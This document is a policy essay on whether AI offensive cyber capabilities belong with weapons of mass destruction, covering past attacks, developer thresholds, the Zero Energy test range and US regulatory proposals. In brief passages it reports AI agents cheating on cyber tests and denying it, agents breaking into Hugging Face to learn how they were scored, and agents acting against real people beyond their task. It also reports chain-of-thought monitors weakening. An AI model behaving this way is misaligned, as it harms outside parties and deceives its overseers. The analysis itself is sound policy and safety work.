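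The premise of everyday use doesn't apply to the narrower class, which excludes spying and theft, much as the chemical convention excludes chlorine at a waterworks. But the evidence on casualties is poor, because the manual's lawyers chose their examples to explain when a cyber operation would count as a use of force and didn't estimate whether anyone could carry one out. The argument about the UN is weaker still, because if discussion were enough, the particle beams that Sweden raised in 1980 would have qualified.

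The officer mainly wanted to deter attacks, by announcing that the United States would trace and punish anyone who caused more than 1,000 casualties. A president could announce that without calling anything a weapon of mass destruction. The proposal would also do little about AI, because a general-purpose model isn't designed to cause mass casualties, even if it might help someone who wants to.

Krepinevich (2012), in *Cyber Warfare*, a study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, asked whether a cyber attack could be catastrophic and found that the answer depends on the definition. If a catastrophe means "extreme misfortune", such as very large costs over many years, repeated attacks on power or banking could cause one. If it means the ruin of a state and its society, only a major nuclear attack clearly qualifies. He called nuclear weapons the gold standard and wrote that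 cyber weapons "barely qualify for a place in the conversation".

He still thought a major cyber attack much more likely than a nuclear one, because many more states and groups could acquire the means and attackers could hope to stay hidden. There was also no clear line between the intrusions states tolerate every day and those that would start a war. On this view, cyber attack scores low on scale but is accessible and hard to attribute, so whether it belongs with weapons of mass destruction depends on which criterion counts most.

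Krepinevich compared cyber weapons with air power in the 1930s, before anyone had seen a major power use it at full force against another advanced state. The comparison is a reason to avoid confidence in either direction, but it doesn't help the case for a new class. Bombers later did much of what people had feared, in Tokyo and elsewhere, and the UN commission still left conventional bombing out of its definition.

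### NotPetya, hospitals and power grids

NotPetya is the usual example of how much damage a cyber attack can do. It began in Ukraine on 27 June 2017 and spread to companies around the world within hours, making their computers unusable. The shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million and reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days. The drug maker Merck lost several hundred million dollars and had to borrow doses of a vaccine from an American government stockpile. The attack also hit a hospital group in Pennsylvania, but nobody has publicly traced a death to it.

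NotPetya's estimated total cost of $10 billion is ten times California's threshold for catastrophic harm, if lost business counts as property. The companies recovered most of their operations within weeks. NotPetya therefore supports Krepinevich's claim that cyber attacks can be very expensive, but it is not evidence that they can kill on a large scale or cause irreparable damage.

Cyberattacks that disrupted hospitals provide the best evidence of deaths. In September 2020 criminals disabled computers at a hospital in Düsseldorf, so an ambulance took a 78-year-old woman to another city, and she died. Prosecutors investigated a possible homicide but concluded that they couldn't prove the delay had killed her. In 2025 a London hospital trust confirmed that a patient had died after a 2024 attack on a blood-testing company, and that a long wait for a test result had contributed to the death.

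Individual cases can't show how often cyberattacks on hospitals kill patients, because a patient who dies during an attack might have died anyway. In 2023 Hannah Neprash and colleagues at the University of Minnesota compared American hospitals before and during attacks. They estimated that ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, killed between 42 and 67 patients on Medicare, the public insurance for older people, from 2016 to 2021. The estimate leaves out patients with other insurance, so the true number is probably higher. But these deaths came from many separate attacks over six years, so a threshold of 50 deaths in a single incident would exclude all of them.

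Cyber attacks on power grids have done less damage than many people expected. In December 2015 Russian hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for up to six hours. A year later they blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. Neither attack is known to have killed anyone. Krepinevich thought the world had yet to see a major power with both the motive and the opportunity to use its cyber forces fully. Russia had both after its full invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Defense Priorities' *Understanding and countering cyber threats* describes the results that year as relatively muted, and suggests that cyber attacks play a supporting rather than a decisive part in war. Russia did much more damage to Ukraine's grid with missiles and drones.

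This record is reassuring, but it doesn't set an upper limit on the harm a future attack could do. In February 2021 a winter storm left millions of Texans without power, some of them for days, and the state counted 246 deaths. In 1975 a typhoon broke the Banqiao dam in China, and the flood and its aftermath killed tens of thousands of people. An attacker who could cause a blackout that long or a dam failure that large would indirectly do mass harm. Nobody has shown that code alone could do either, and dams and grids have manual controls and staff who can use them.

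### How developers define a dangerous cyber ability

OpenAI's framework has two cyber thresholds. As OpenAI words them, a model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or by automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. It reaches Critical if it can do either of two things without human help:

- find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and write working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw);
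- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the High threshold for cyber depends on "automating", although a model might make human hackers far more effective well before it could replace them. At least on a literal reading, a model could therefore provide a great deal of uplift and stay below High. OpenAI orders its biology thresholds the other way, with help for novices at the lower one.

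Other developers are less specific. In September 2025, Google worded its cyber threshold much like its CBRN threshold. Anthropic's May 2025 policy kept cyber operations under review but set no formal threshold for them.

Models moved quickly through OpenAI's levels. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27% on a set of hacking puzzles in August 2025, and a successor scored 76% three months later. OpenAI then began planning as though every new model might reach High. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company couldn't rule out Critical for a forthcoming model, Astra. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about four weeks later. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the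 model had found previously unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system.

The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In August the company tightened its security and paused only the internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements. OpenAI decides whether those requirements meet the Critical standard, and if they do, the partial pause is consistent with the framework.

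The August safeguards included monitors that read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. InfoQ reports that, according to the document published with Astra, such monitoring had become substantially less effective. The company was therefore relying partly on a safeguard that had weakened in the model where it was most needed.

OpenAI limited the released version of GPT-6 Astra to defensive uses and opened its stronger functions in stages to approved defenders, according to ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026).

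### Zero Energy

The UK's AI Security Institute tests cyber ability on ranges, which are simulated networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company. On 1 December, the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved the hardest range the institute has built.

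Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for the model to find, but the designers put none in Zero Energy, which followed many of the practices that security experts recommend.

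| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

For such a small test, twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of a high success rate. If the model's true rate were below 78%, such a streak would happen less than one time in twenty. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is a little less certain because it leaves out runs that didn't finish. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that he and his colleagues had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". Now that a model solves the range every time, it can only show whether the next model does so faster or more cheaply.

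The test left out obstacles that a real attacker would face. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), nobody was watching the network for intruders, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't show what a member of the public could do with the model. Because nobody was monitoring it, the test network was much more like that of a small hospital or a town's water company than that of a bank, which has staff on watch at night.

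Cheating can also inflate scores on cyber tests. In July the institute checked five leading models for cheating on cyber tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five did and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. Breaking the rules matters less in a hacking test than in a biology exam, since real attackers break rules too. It inflates a score only if the model uses a shortcut that real networks don't have, such as an accessible file of answers.

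### Warnings and break-ins

Governments had begun to warn about these abilities before the Zero Energy result. The Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, warned about AI and cyber attack in June 2026. On the day of the Zero Energy result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* summarises its advice as exposing fewer systems to the internet and installing security fixes within hours. These agencies see attacks that the public doesn't, which gives their warnings some weight, but they also have strong reason to warn early, because people will blame them if they don't. Their advice applies whether or not AI is classed with weapons of mass destruction.

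Senator Mark Warner's account of what Anthropic's Mythos did on classified American systems is harder to assess, and some people have doubted it. For Zero Energy, outsiders know that no one was defending the network and that the safeguards were off. Nobody outside government can find out whether the same was true of a test on classified systems, or how much access the model had at the start. Until someone publishes those conditions, the account is a reason to investigate, but it is weaker evidence than a measured result.

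Several incidents this year involved real victims. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how their own test was scored. OpenAI says that Astra wasn't involved.

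The British AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that agents in one of the institute's cyber tests took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. The institute paused its riskiest tests and resumed most of them around the start of October, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. The agents had internet access because real attackers have it, so safer tests may also be less realistic.

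Both cases are better evidence of ability than a simulation, because the targets were real. They are also evidence that an attack can happen without anyone ordering it, which no cyber range measures. From what is publicly known, neither came close to causing 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The break-in at Hugging Face would fit the part of the American definition about acting without meaningful human oversight, but not the part about harm.

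### What is left of the five premises

The evidence from 2026 barely changes the premise that the lethality of cyber attacks is unproven. Hospital attacks had already shown that cyber attacks contribute to individual deaths, and the new tests and incidents included no mass-casualty attack. But the premise only describes what has happened so far, and it is less reassuring now that the ability to break into a protected network costs a few hundred dollars. The death toll may have been low partly because few past attackers could do this.

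Cyber weapons still cause harm indirectly, but that is not a strong reason to exclude them. The 1948 definition is based on destructive effect and doesn't require the effect to be direct. It includes radiological weapons, although most of their harm would also be indirect. Defenders do have more chances to interrupt indirect harm, for instance by running a pump by hand.

There is still no legal consensus, and a test result can't create one. Everyday use of cyber weapons will probably grow as attacks become cheaper, which strengthens that premise against classing cyber weapons in general as weapons of mass destruction. This growth doesn't affect the officer's narrower class, because no mass-casualty cyberattack is known.

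AI weakens the premise about physical form, but only for models that a company keeps on its own servers. A government can order the company to withdraw such a model, as the American government did with two of Anthropic's in June, but nobody can remove a skilled hacker's knowledge.

The biggest change is to an assumption behind much of the older debate, that serious cyber attacks need a state's money and staff. Yannakogeorgos argues in *The Unique Characteristics of Cyber Weapons* that finding unknown flaws, gaining access to industrial systems and carrying out the attack take a great deal of money and skill, and that this is why only Stuxnet had physically destroyed anything when he wrote. Zero Energy shows that a model can now break into a network, but it simulates a company's network rather than a power station's machinery, so the rest of his argument is untested.

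### From a software flaw to a death

In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for security work. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model wrote working exploits for 948 known flaws in the Linux operating system, compared with 166 for an earlier model. This increase does not show that the newer model is almost six times as dangerous to human life.

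An exploit gets an attacker into a computer. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* explains that the damage depends on the payload, the part of a cyber weapon that acts once inside. The same exploit can let a spy copy files or a saboteur erase them, and the effects range from insignificant to very large. Even a victim who notices an intrusion usually can't tell whether it is meant for spying or sabotage.

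Several more things have to happen before anyone dies. The computer has to control or support something that people depend on. The attacker has to want to disrupt it and know how, which for a chemical plant means understanding the plant. Safety equipment and staff have to fail to step in, and the disruption has to last longer than people can manage without the service. In 2017 hackers got into the safety system of a Saudi petrochemical plant, which could have led to an explosion, but the system shut the plant down.

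More flaws lead to more deaths only if a shortage of flaws is holding attackers back, which often isn't the case. NotPetya succeeded with a flaw that Microsoft had already patched, because many companies hadn't installed the patch. If attackers already have more ways in than they use, another 948 flaws may change very little. If they lack knowledge of power stations, a better test would measure whether a model can supply it.

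### When defenders use the same model

Searching for software flaws can help defenders repair them as well as help attackers exploit them. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to find and confirm flaws while staying within limits that researchers set. Bot Mutiny reports that the model found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, soon began to fix them. A capability evaluation would count those 81 flaws as evidence of danger, even though finding them helped make Firefox safer for its users.

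Whether a model helps attackers or defenders more depends on who has it and how quickly repairs follow. Suppose attackers find a particular flaw at a rate of $a$ per year and defenders at a rate of $d$, and defenders need $T$ years to repair it once they know. If both search steadily and independently, the chance that attackers find the flaw before the repair is

$$1 - \frac{d}{a+d}\,e^{-aT} .$$

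The fraction is the chance that defenders find the flaw first, and the exponential term is the chance that attackers then fail to find it in time. The table uses invented rates and assumes a model that makes any search five times as fast.

| Who has the model | $a$ | $d$ | Time to repair | Attackers get there in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | 4 | 5 weeks | 27% |
| Defenders only | 1 | 20 | 5 weeks | 13% |
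| Both | 5 | 20 | 5 weeks | 51% |
| Both | 5 | 20 | 1 day | 21% |

If patching still takes five weeks, giving attackers and defenders the same help nearly doubles the danger, because attackers search for flaws faster during that time. But if patching takes a day, everyone is safer than before the model existed. This is why the NCSC advises installing patches within hours, and it supports OpenAI's decision to give approved defenders its strongest version first.

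The example is too favorable to defenders in one respect. Publishing a repair shows attackers where the flaw was, so their rate rises just when owners most need time to install it. A browser can update itself overnight, but a water company may have to wait for a planned shutdown before it updates the computers that run its pumps, and it may have no staff who could use GPT-6 Cyber if OpenAI offered it. Defenders' use of AI therefore lowers the risk least where an attack is most likely to kill.

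### Cyber tests and the four criteria

OpenAI has published something close to its own set of criteria for deciding which capabilities to track most closely. A capability qualifies if it could plausibly cause severe harm, if tests can measure it, and if the harm would be both "net new" and "instantaneous or irremediable". Severe harm means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Harm is net new if the same person couldn't have done it on that scale or at that cost with the tools of 2021.

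This list includes scale and accessibility but not attribution. It includes irreversibility only as an alternative to immediacy, so immediate harm qualifies even if people can repair it. The condition that tests can measure the danger makes sense for a company deciding what to test, but using it to define a legal class would exempt the dangers that are hardest to study.

OpenAI gives its highest cyber rating, "Critical", to an ability that has never caused severe harm as OpenAI defines it. NotPetya caused $10 billion in damage, at most a twentieth of what the definition requires. The rating is a forecast of what the ability could do. That is reasonable for a precaution, but it means that "Critical" describes skill at breaking into systems, and someone still has to judge how large the resulting disaster would be.

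| Criterion | Closest measure in use | Not measured |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Whether a model takes over a whole simulated network | Harm to people who depend on the network |
| Irreversibility | None | How long recovery would take, and what would be lost for good |
| Attribution | On some ranges, whether defenders notice the intrusion | Whether investigators could identify the attacker |
| Accessibility | Time, cost and human help needed; the lag of open-weight models | Whether more people would attack |

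Testers could come closer to measuring scale by connecting a range to a simulation of a water or power system and recording how many simulated homes lose service, and for how long. This wouldn't give a death toll, but emergency planners know far more about the effects of a three-day power cut than about those of a stolen password. Adding a team that restores the network would give a first measure of irreversibility, which could be compared with Maersk's ten-day recovery. Stolen secrets would need a separate score, because restoring a computer doesn't undo the theft.

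As in biology, the tests measure accessibility best. The $7,500 budget that Amazon assumed for its hypothetical attackers would pay for more than 40 median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. At present a criminal can't buy those runs, because the public version has safeguards. How long this barrier lasts depends partly on open-weight models. The AI Security Institute found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months. If the narrower gap holds for harder tasks, which nobody has yet shown, an open-weight model could match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027.

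## From a test result to a legal class: who decides, and by what rule

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cyber attack and then decided for itself what that rating required. If a government designated the capability instead, an official would make the first decision and the law would settle much of the second. The argument for designation has three premises:

1. Tests can reveal which models are hazardous enough to need special controls.
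2. A public body can set the line between those models and the rest.
3. The controls that follow reduce risk by more than they cost.

The argument for classing an AI capability with weapons of mass destruction needs a sound test, an official with the authority to act on the result, and a rule that does more good than harm. Even a perfect test achieves little if nobody may act on it, and an official with ample powers can still impose a harmful rule. The argument doesn't have to show that a model is a weapon, because a model could deserve controls as strict as those on CBRN weapons without being one.

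### Thresholds without numbers

Developers have been trying to set such a line for longer than governments have. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the highest score on every criterion would have scored 54% overall.

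Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, meaning the greatest probability and severity of harm it will accept. Thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition. A tolerance in the reviewers' sense would be, for example, "less than one chance in 10,000 a year of an attack that kills 1,000 people". Outsiders could object that this was too lax, and they would notice if the company loosened it. Stelling and colleagues also want companies to pair each measure of danger with a measure of safeguards, so that a given score on a dangerous task requires a given level of protection. Most frameworks instead used phrases like "may consider", even for steps as serious as pausing development.

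The scores rate companies' written policies rather than their practices, so a company with a vague policy might still test carefully. The review predates the 2026 revisions by Google and Anthropic, but those versions still refer to "severe scale" and "serious potential for catastrophic damages" without giving a number, so the finding about thresholds still holds. Vague wording matters more once a framework has legal force. California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation.

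Outside testers aren't ready to fill the gap. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposal for federal rules, warned that the proposal's most important requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, rely on methods that don't yet exist and that it expected to take years to build. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are giving outside evaluators more work, amid doubts about the science and the evaluators' independence.

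A defender of the first premise could point out that the 8 kg of plutonium nuclear inspectors use as a guide is also a rough figure, but that figure started from the physics of a chain reaction, and exceeding it leads only to more inspection. Current tests can rank models. On the Zero Energy range, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and GPT-6.2 Astra always did. But no test shows which score corresponds to mass destruction. The first premise therefore supports a duty to accept inspection, but not a ban or a prison sentence.

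### Testing with or without safeguards

A regulator also has to decide whether to test a model with its safeguards on or off. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, for example, are the same underlying model, and Fable is the version with strong biology safeguards. A test with safeguards on might put only Mythos in the mass-destruction class, while a test with them off would put both there.

Testing a model with its safeguards on shows what an ordinary customer can do with it, and rewards companies for building good safeguards. Testing without them shows what someone could do with stolen weights, and roughly what they could do with a jailbreak, a request worded to get past the safeguards.

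A sensible rule would class the capability by the test without safeguards, because safeguards can fail suddenly while the ability remains. The safeguards would then determine what the company must do. Fable and Mythos would be in the same class, but Anthropic could sell Fable more freely. A model with published weights would get no credit for its safeguards, since users can remove them.

The second step requires a way to judge how serious a failed safeguard is. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a scale modelled on the one security teams use for software flaws. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the scale grades a jailbreak by how much capability it adds, how broad it is and how easily people can use it. A trick that extracts one answer after days of work would presumably rate far below one that anyone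 can paste into a chat to unlock everything. The scale looks useful, but the forum's members sell the models, so a regulator would want to do its own grading.

### What a wrong classification costs

Suppose that regulators test 200 models, of which 10 are hazardous. The test flags 8 of those 10, but it also flags 19 of the 190 harmless ones. About 30% of the 27 flagged models are hazardous. Each hazardous model would do 10 units of expected harm without controls. Controlling a model prevents any such harm but also loses 1 unit of benefits, such as research that scientists could have done with it.

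Wrongly classing a harmless model then wastes 1 unit of controls. Leaving out a hazardous model causes 10 units of harm and avoids 1 unit of controls, for a net loss of 9. The table gives the total losses from three policies under these assumptions and two others.

| Policy | Controls cost 1 and prevent all harm | Controls cost 5 and prevent all harm | Controls cost 1 and prevent half the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
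| Class no models | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Class the 27 flagged models | 47 | 155 | 87 |
| Class all 200 models | 200 | 1,000 | 250 |

Cheap controls on the flagged models are clearly worthwhile. With expensive controls, the same test does more harm than good, and regulators would do better to class nothing. If $p$ is the chance that a flagged model is hazardous, $H$ the expected harm, $r$ the share of it that controls prevent and $C$ the cost of controls, classing the model is worthwhile when

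$$p \times r \times H > C .$$

In the example, $p$ is 0.3, which is high enough to justify the cheap controls, where $p$ must be above 0.1, but not the expensive ones, where it must be above 0.5. A regulator could therefore reasonably apply the cheap controls to a model whose danger it can't rule out. The pass mark should depend on its purpose, with a lower score triggering an inspection than a ban.

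The third column resembles a world where attackers can use a slightly weaker open-weight model instead. The controls are still worth having there, but by a much smaller margin. Nobody knows the real values of $p$ or $H$, and a wrong guess about $H$ could reverse the answer.

### The June order against Anthropic

The American government has already restricted two models without a published test. On 12 June 2026 it forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) reports that Anthropic disputed the action and described the jailbreak that triggered it as narrow and not universal. Anthropic restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government.

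The Commerce Department used export controls on the two models. Its general authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows it to restrict dual-use items on national security grounds, but it remains unclear which provision it applied. The act sets no capability level at which a model becomes subject to control. Legally, the action treated the models as sensitive exports and did not class them with weapons of mass destruction.

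Export law is also an awkward way to stop misuse at home, since its purpose is to keep items from foreign buyers and users. A company that can't reliably separate foreign users from American ones may have to cut off everyone. The June order is good evidence that a government can act quickly against a hosted model, but not that officials can set a clear threshold, because no one outside the negotiations could tell from it which other models were at risk of a similar order.

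### A framework that outsiders can't read

A June executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies give the government access to their leading models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government has created one in practice.

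In August, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that officials were working with companies on secret safety measures and that lawmakers called the administration's strategy "ad-hoc". The nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the framework, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026).

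Keeping test questions secret makes sense because developers could train models on them, and questions about weapons may themselves be dangerous. Neither reason applies to the pass mark or the consequences of failing. If those are secret too, the public can't tell whether two companies with the same result get the same treatment.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would write the power to stop a model into law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill in July with the backing of Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that they took it from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act.

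The bill copies the states' figures for deaths and damage but adds cyber weapons to the CBRN weapons in its definition of catastrophic risk. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The process has several steps:

- The secretary may first issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. It lapses after 45 days at the latest.
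- The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, at which the secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
- A final order requires a written finding and lapses after 90 days. The secretary may renew it only on a new finding.
- A company that violates an order faces a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a person who does so wilfully faces up to ten years in prison.

The bill gives test results a surprisingly small role. Before making a finding, the secretary must apply any relevant test methods that the department has published, but a provisional order needs no technical assessment. The word "imminent" also restricts the secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" one. On a literal reading, any model that poses a foreseeable risk today poses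 a present one. A court might insist on something closer to the ordinary meaning of "imminent".

The largest developers would also have to hire independent verification organisations, which the Commerce Department would license. They would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of probability and magnitude. Under that rule, a model worth $200 billion a year could pass despite a 10% yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The guidelines for listing chemicals also weigh danger against peaceful use, but only to decide how closely inspectors watch a chemical.

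The bill applies only to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Officials could raise that threshold but not lower it, even though the bill would require them to consider more efficient training, which is a reason to lower it.

An emergency order would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This would prevent the government from repeating the June action on that ground. It would also prevent the president from restricting a model as a weapon of mass destruction on that ground, which would otherwise be possible after the fentanyl order. The government might avoid the clause by giving a different reason, such as espionage.

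After the break-in at Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models, according to Kelley (2026) in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*. By 17 September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, as Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

Senators have discussed a different rule, a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. Asking the developer for proof makes sense while tests are weak, because the developer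 knows its model best. But if the law doesn't define reasonable steps, the developer can't know when it has proved enough.

### Hazard levels

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026), a proposal that names no sponsor, comes closer to an actual class. The government would publish AI hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyber attack and loss of control, with required safeguards for each level. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would set the levels together within six months. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to their models and buildings.

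The scheme borrows from the existing grades for nuclear buildings and biology laboratories. It doesn't set a single threshold between weapon and product, which suits tests that can rank models but can't determine when one becomes a weapon. It also leaves public agencies to define the hazard, so a company couldn't avoid a level by rewriting its own policy.

Six months looks very short, given that the Institute for Security and Technology expects the underlying methods to take years. The agencies are also supposed to test the levels against real incidents. Incidents from 2026 could help with the lower levels, but no known AI incident has caused anything like mass destruction, so the top of the scale would still depend on expert judgement. The plan has no named sponsor, which makes it hard to judge whether it has any chance of becoming law.

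| Route | Who decides | What triggers control | How control ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control action of June 2026 | Commerce Department | Reportedly a jailbreak | It ended after an agreement with Anthropic |
| Voluntary framework | Government and companies | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | Finding of imminent catastrophic risk | The order lapses, the secretary rescinds it or a court sets it aside |
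| Hazard-level proposal | Several federal agencies | A model's hazard level | Not specified |

Other governments are working on the same problem. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in regulation, including the lack of defined harms and acceptable risks, which comes first, and the lack of statutory access to models and of a power to stop them. China's National Technical Committee 260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) has an appendix of principles for grading AI risks. If each country grades risks differently, a model could be in the strictest class in one country and an ordinary product in another.

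The second premise is right that governments have the authority to decide, but it overstates how developed the rule is. Legislatures can empower an agency to set a threshold, and the Commerce Department acted without waiting for a new law. But no government has yet published a test, a score and a consequence that a developer could read in advance.

### The limits of nuclear comparisons

Much of the case for strict controls relies on comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that this comparison misdirects policy. A nuclear weapon causes harm directly, while the harm from AI comes later, when people use a released model maliciously. She quotes two experts who see no nuclear equivalent to releasing a general-purpose capability that the public can use and improve.

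If she is right, controls designed for a few warheads in government hands will heavily burden millions of legitimate users, including the many hospitals that could use a model that is good at biology. The criticism has less force against comparisons with microbes and toxic chemicals, which, like AI models, have civilian uses and do harm through whoever obtains them. Governments control those partly by checking who gets access. The November proposal draws on rules for pathogens as well as for nuclear facilities, so Gibbons's criticism only partly applies to it.

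She accepts that the comparison is useful in one respect. An American president alone can order a nuclear launch, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. This is an argument for giving someone else a say in the release, whatever the model's legal class.

### Sharing information about threats

Rebecca Hersman, who used to run the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, thinks a lack of shared facts is a bigger problem for officials and companies than a lack of powers. She describes the June dispute as a "pickup game" in which the two sides invented the rules as they went. Hersman proposes an AI threat fusion centre, where the government and developers would pool what they know about attempts to misuse models. Such attempts are common in cyber security, where channels for reporting them exist, but rare in biology, where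 much of the intelligence is highly classified and companies and the government have no established way to share it.

A centre of this kind could supply information about who is trying to carry out an attack and what is holding them back, which capability tests can't measure. Hersman cites a benchmark on which models outperformed 94% of expert virologists, but she adds that it measures knowledge, not weaponisation. If intelligence agencies knew that a group already had the knowledge but lacked laboratory skill, a model's gains on that benchmark would matter less than its ability to guide laboratory work.

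One objection to basing a public rule on secret intelligence is that if an official restricts a model because of a classified report, the developer may be unable to challenge the decision and the public can't check it. The best compromise is probably to use intelligence to choose which abilities to test and whom to warn, and to base the designation on tests with published methods.

### Regulatory capture

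Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the rules serve the industry instead of the public. In AI, the worry is that the leading companies will choose standards they already meet, or standards that newer rivals can't afford to meet.

There are grounds for suspicion. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed setting up their own standards body to test models before release, as Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. The idea for the body came from an essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modelled it on the American brokerage industry's self-regulator. The act would also spare companies from new state duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says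 this clause targets laws such as those of California, New York and Illinois.

OpenAI replies in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that rules should concentrate on the gravest risks and avoid "locking today's industry structure into law". The act partly does this. Its heaviest routine duties fall on developers with both more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, so a start-up wouldn't need to pay for a verifier. An emergency order could still apply to a small company that had trained a large enough model.

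A company's support for a bill is weak evidence of capture, since companies sometimes want the same thing as the public. A better test is who can overrule the company. Under the act, verifiers must show that they are independent of the industry, but each developer chooses and retains its own verifier. That gives the verifier a reason to keep its client happy, although it could lose its licence for poor work.

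Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would start with government examiners instead. Under its August blueprint (ARI, 2026), private verifiers could assist only once there was a market robust enough to resist capture. In a September letter to the Senate, published by ARI (2026), a coalition demands that the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards.

Government examiners can also be captured, meaning that they come to favor the companies they test. Those who spend years inside one company may come to see its problems as its managers do, and some will hope to work there. Rotating examiners between companies and publishing their findings would help. The risk of capture doesn't justify letting developers assess their own systems. It therefore affects who should run the tests more than whether the legal class should exist.

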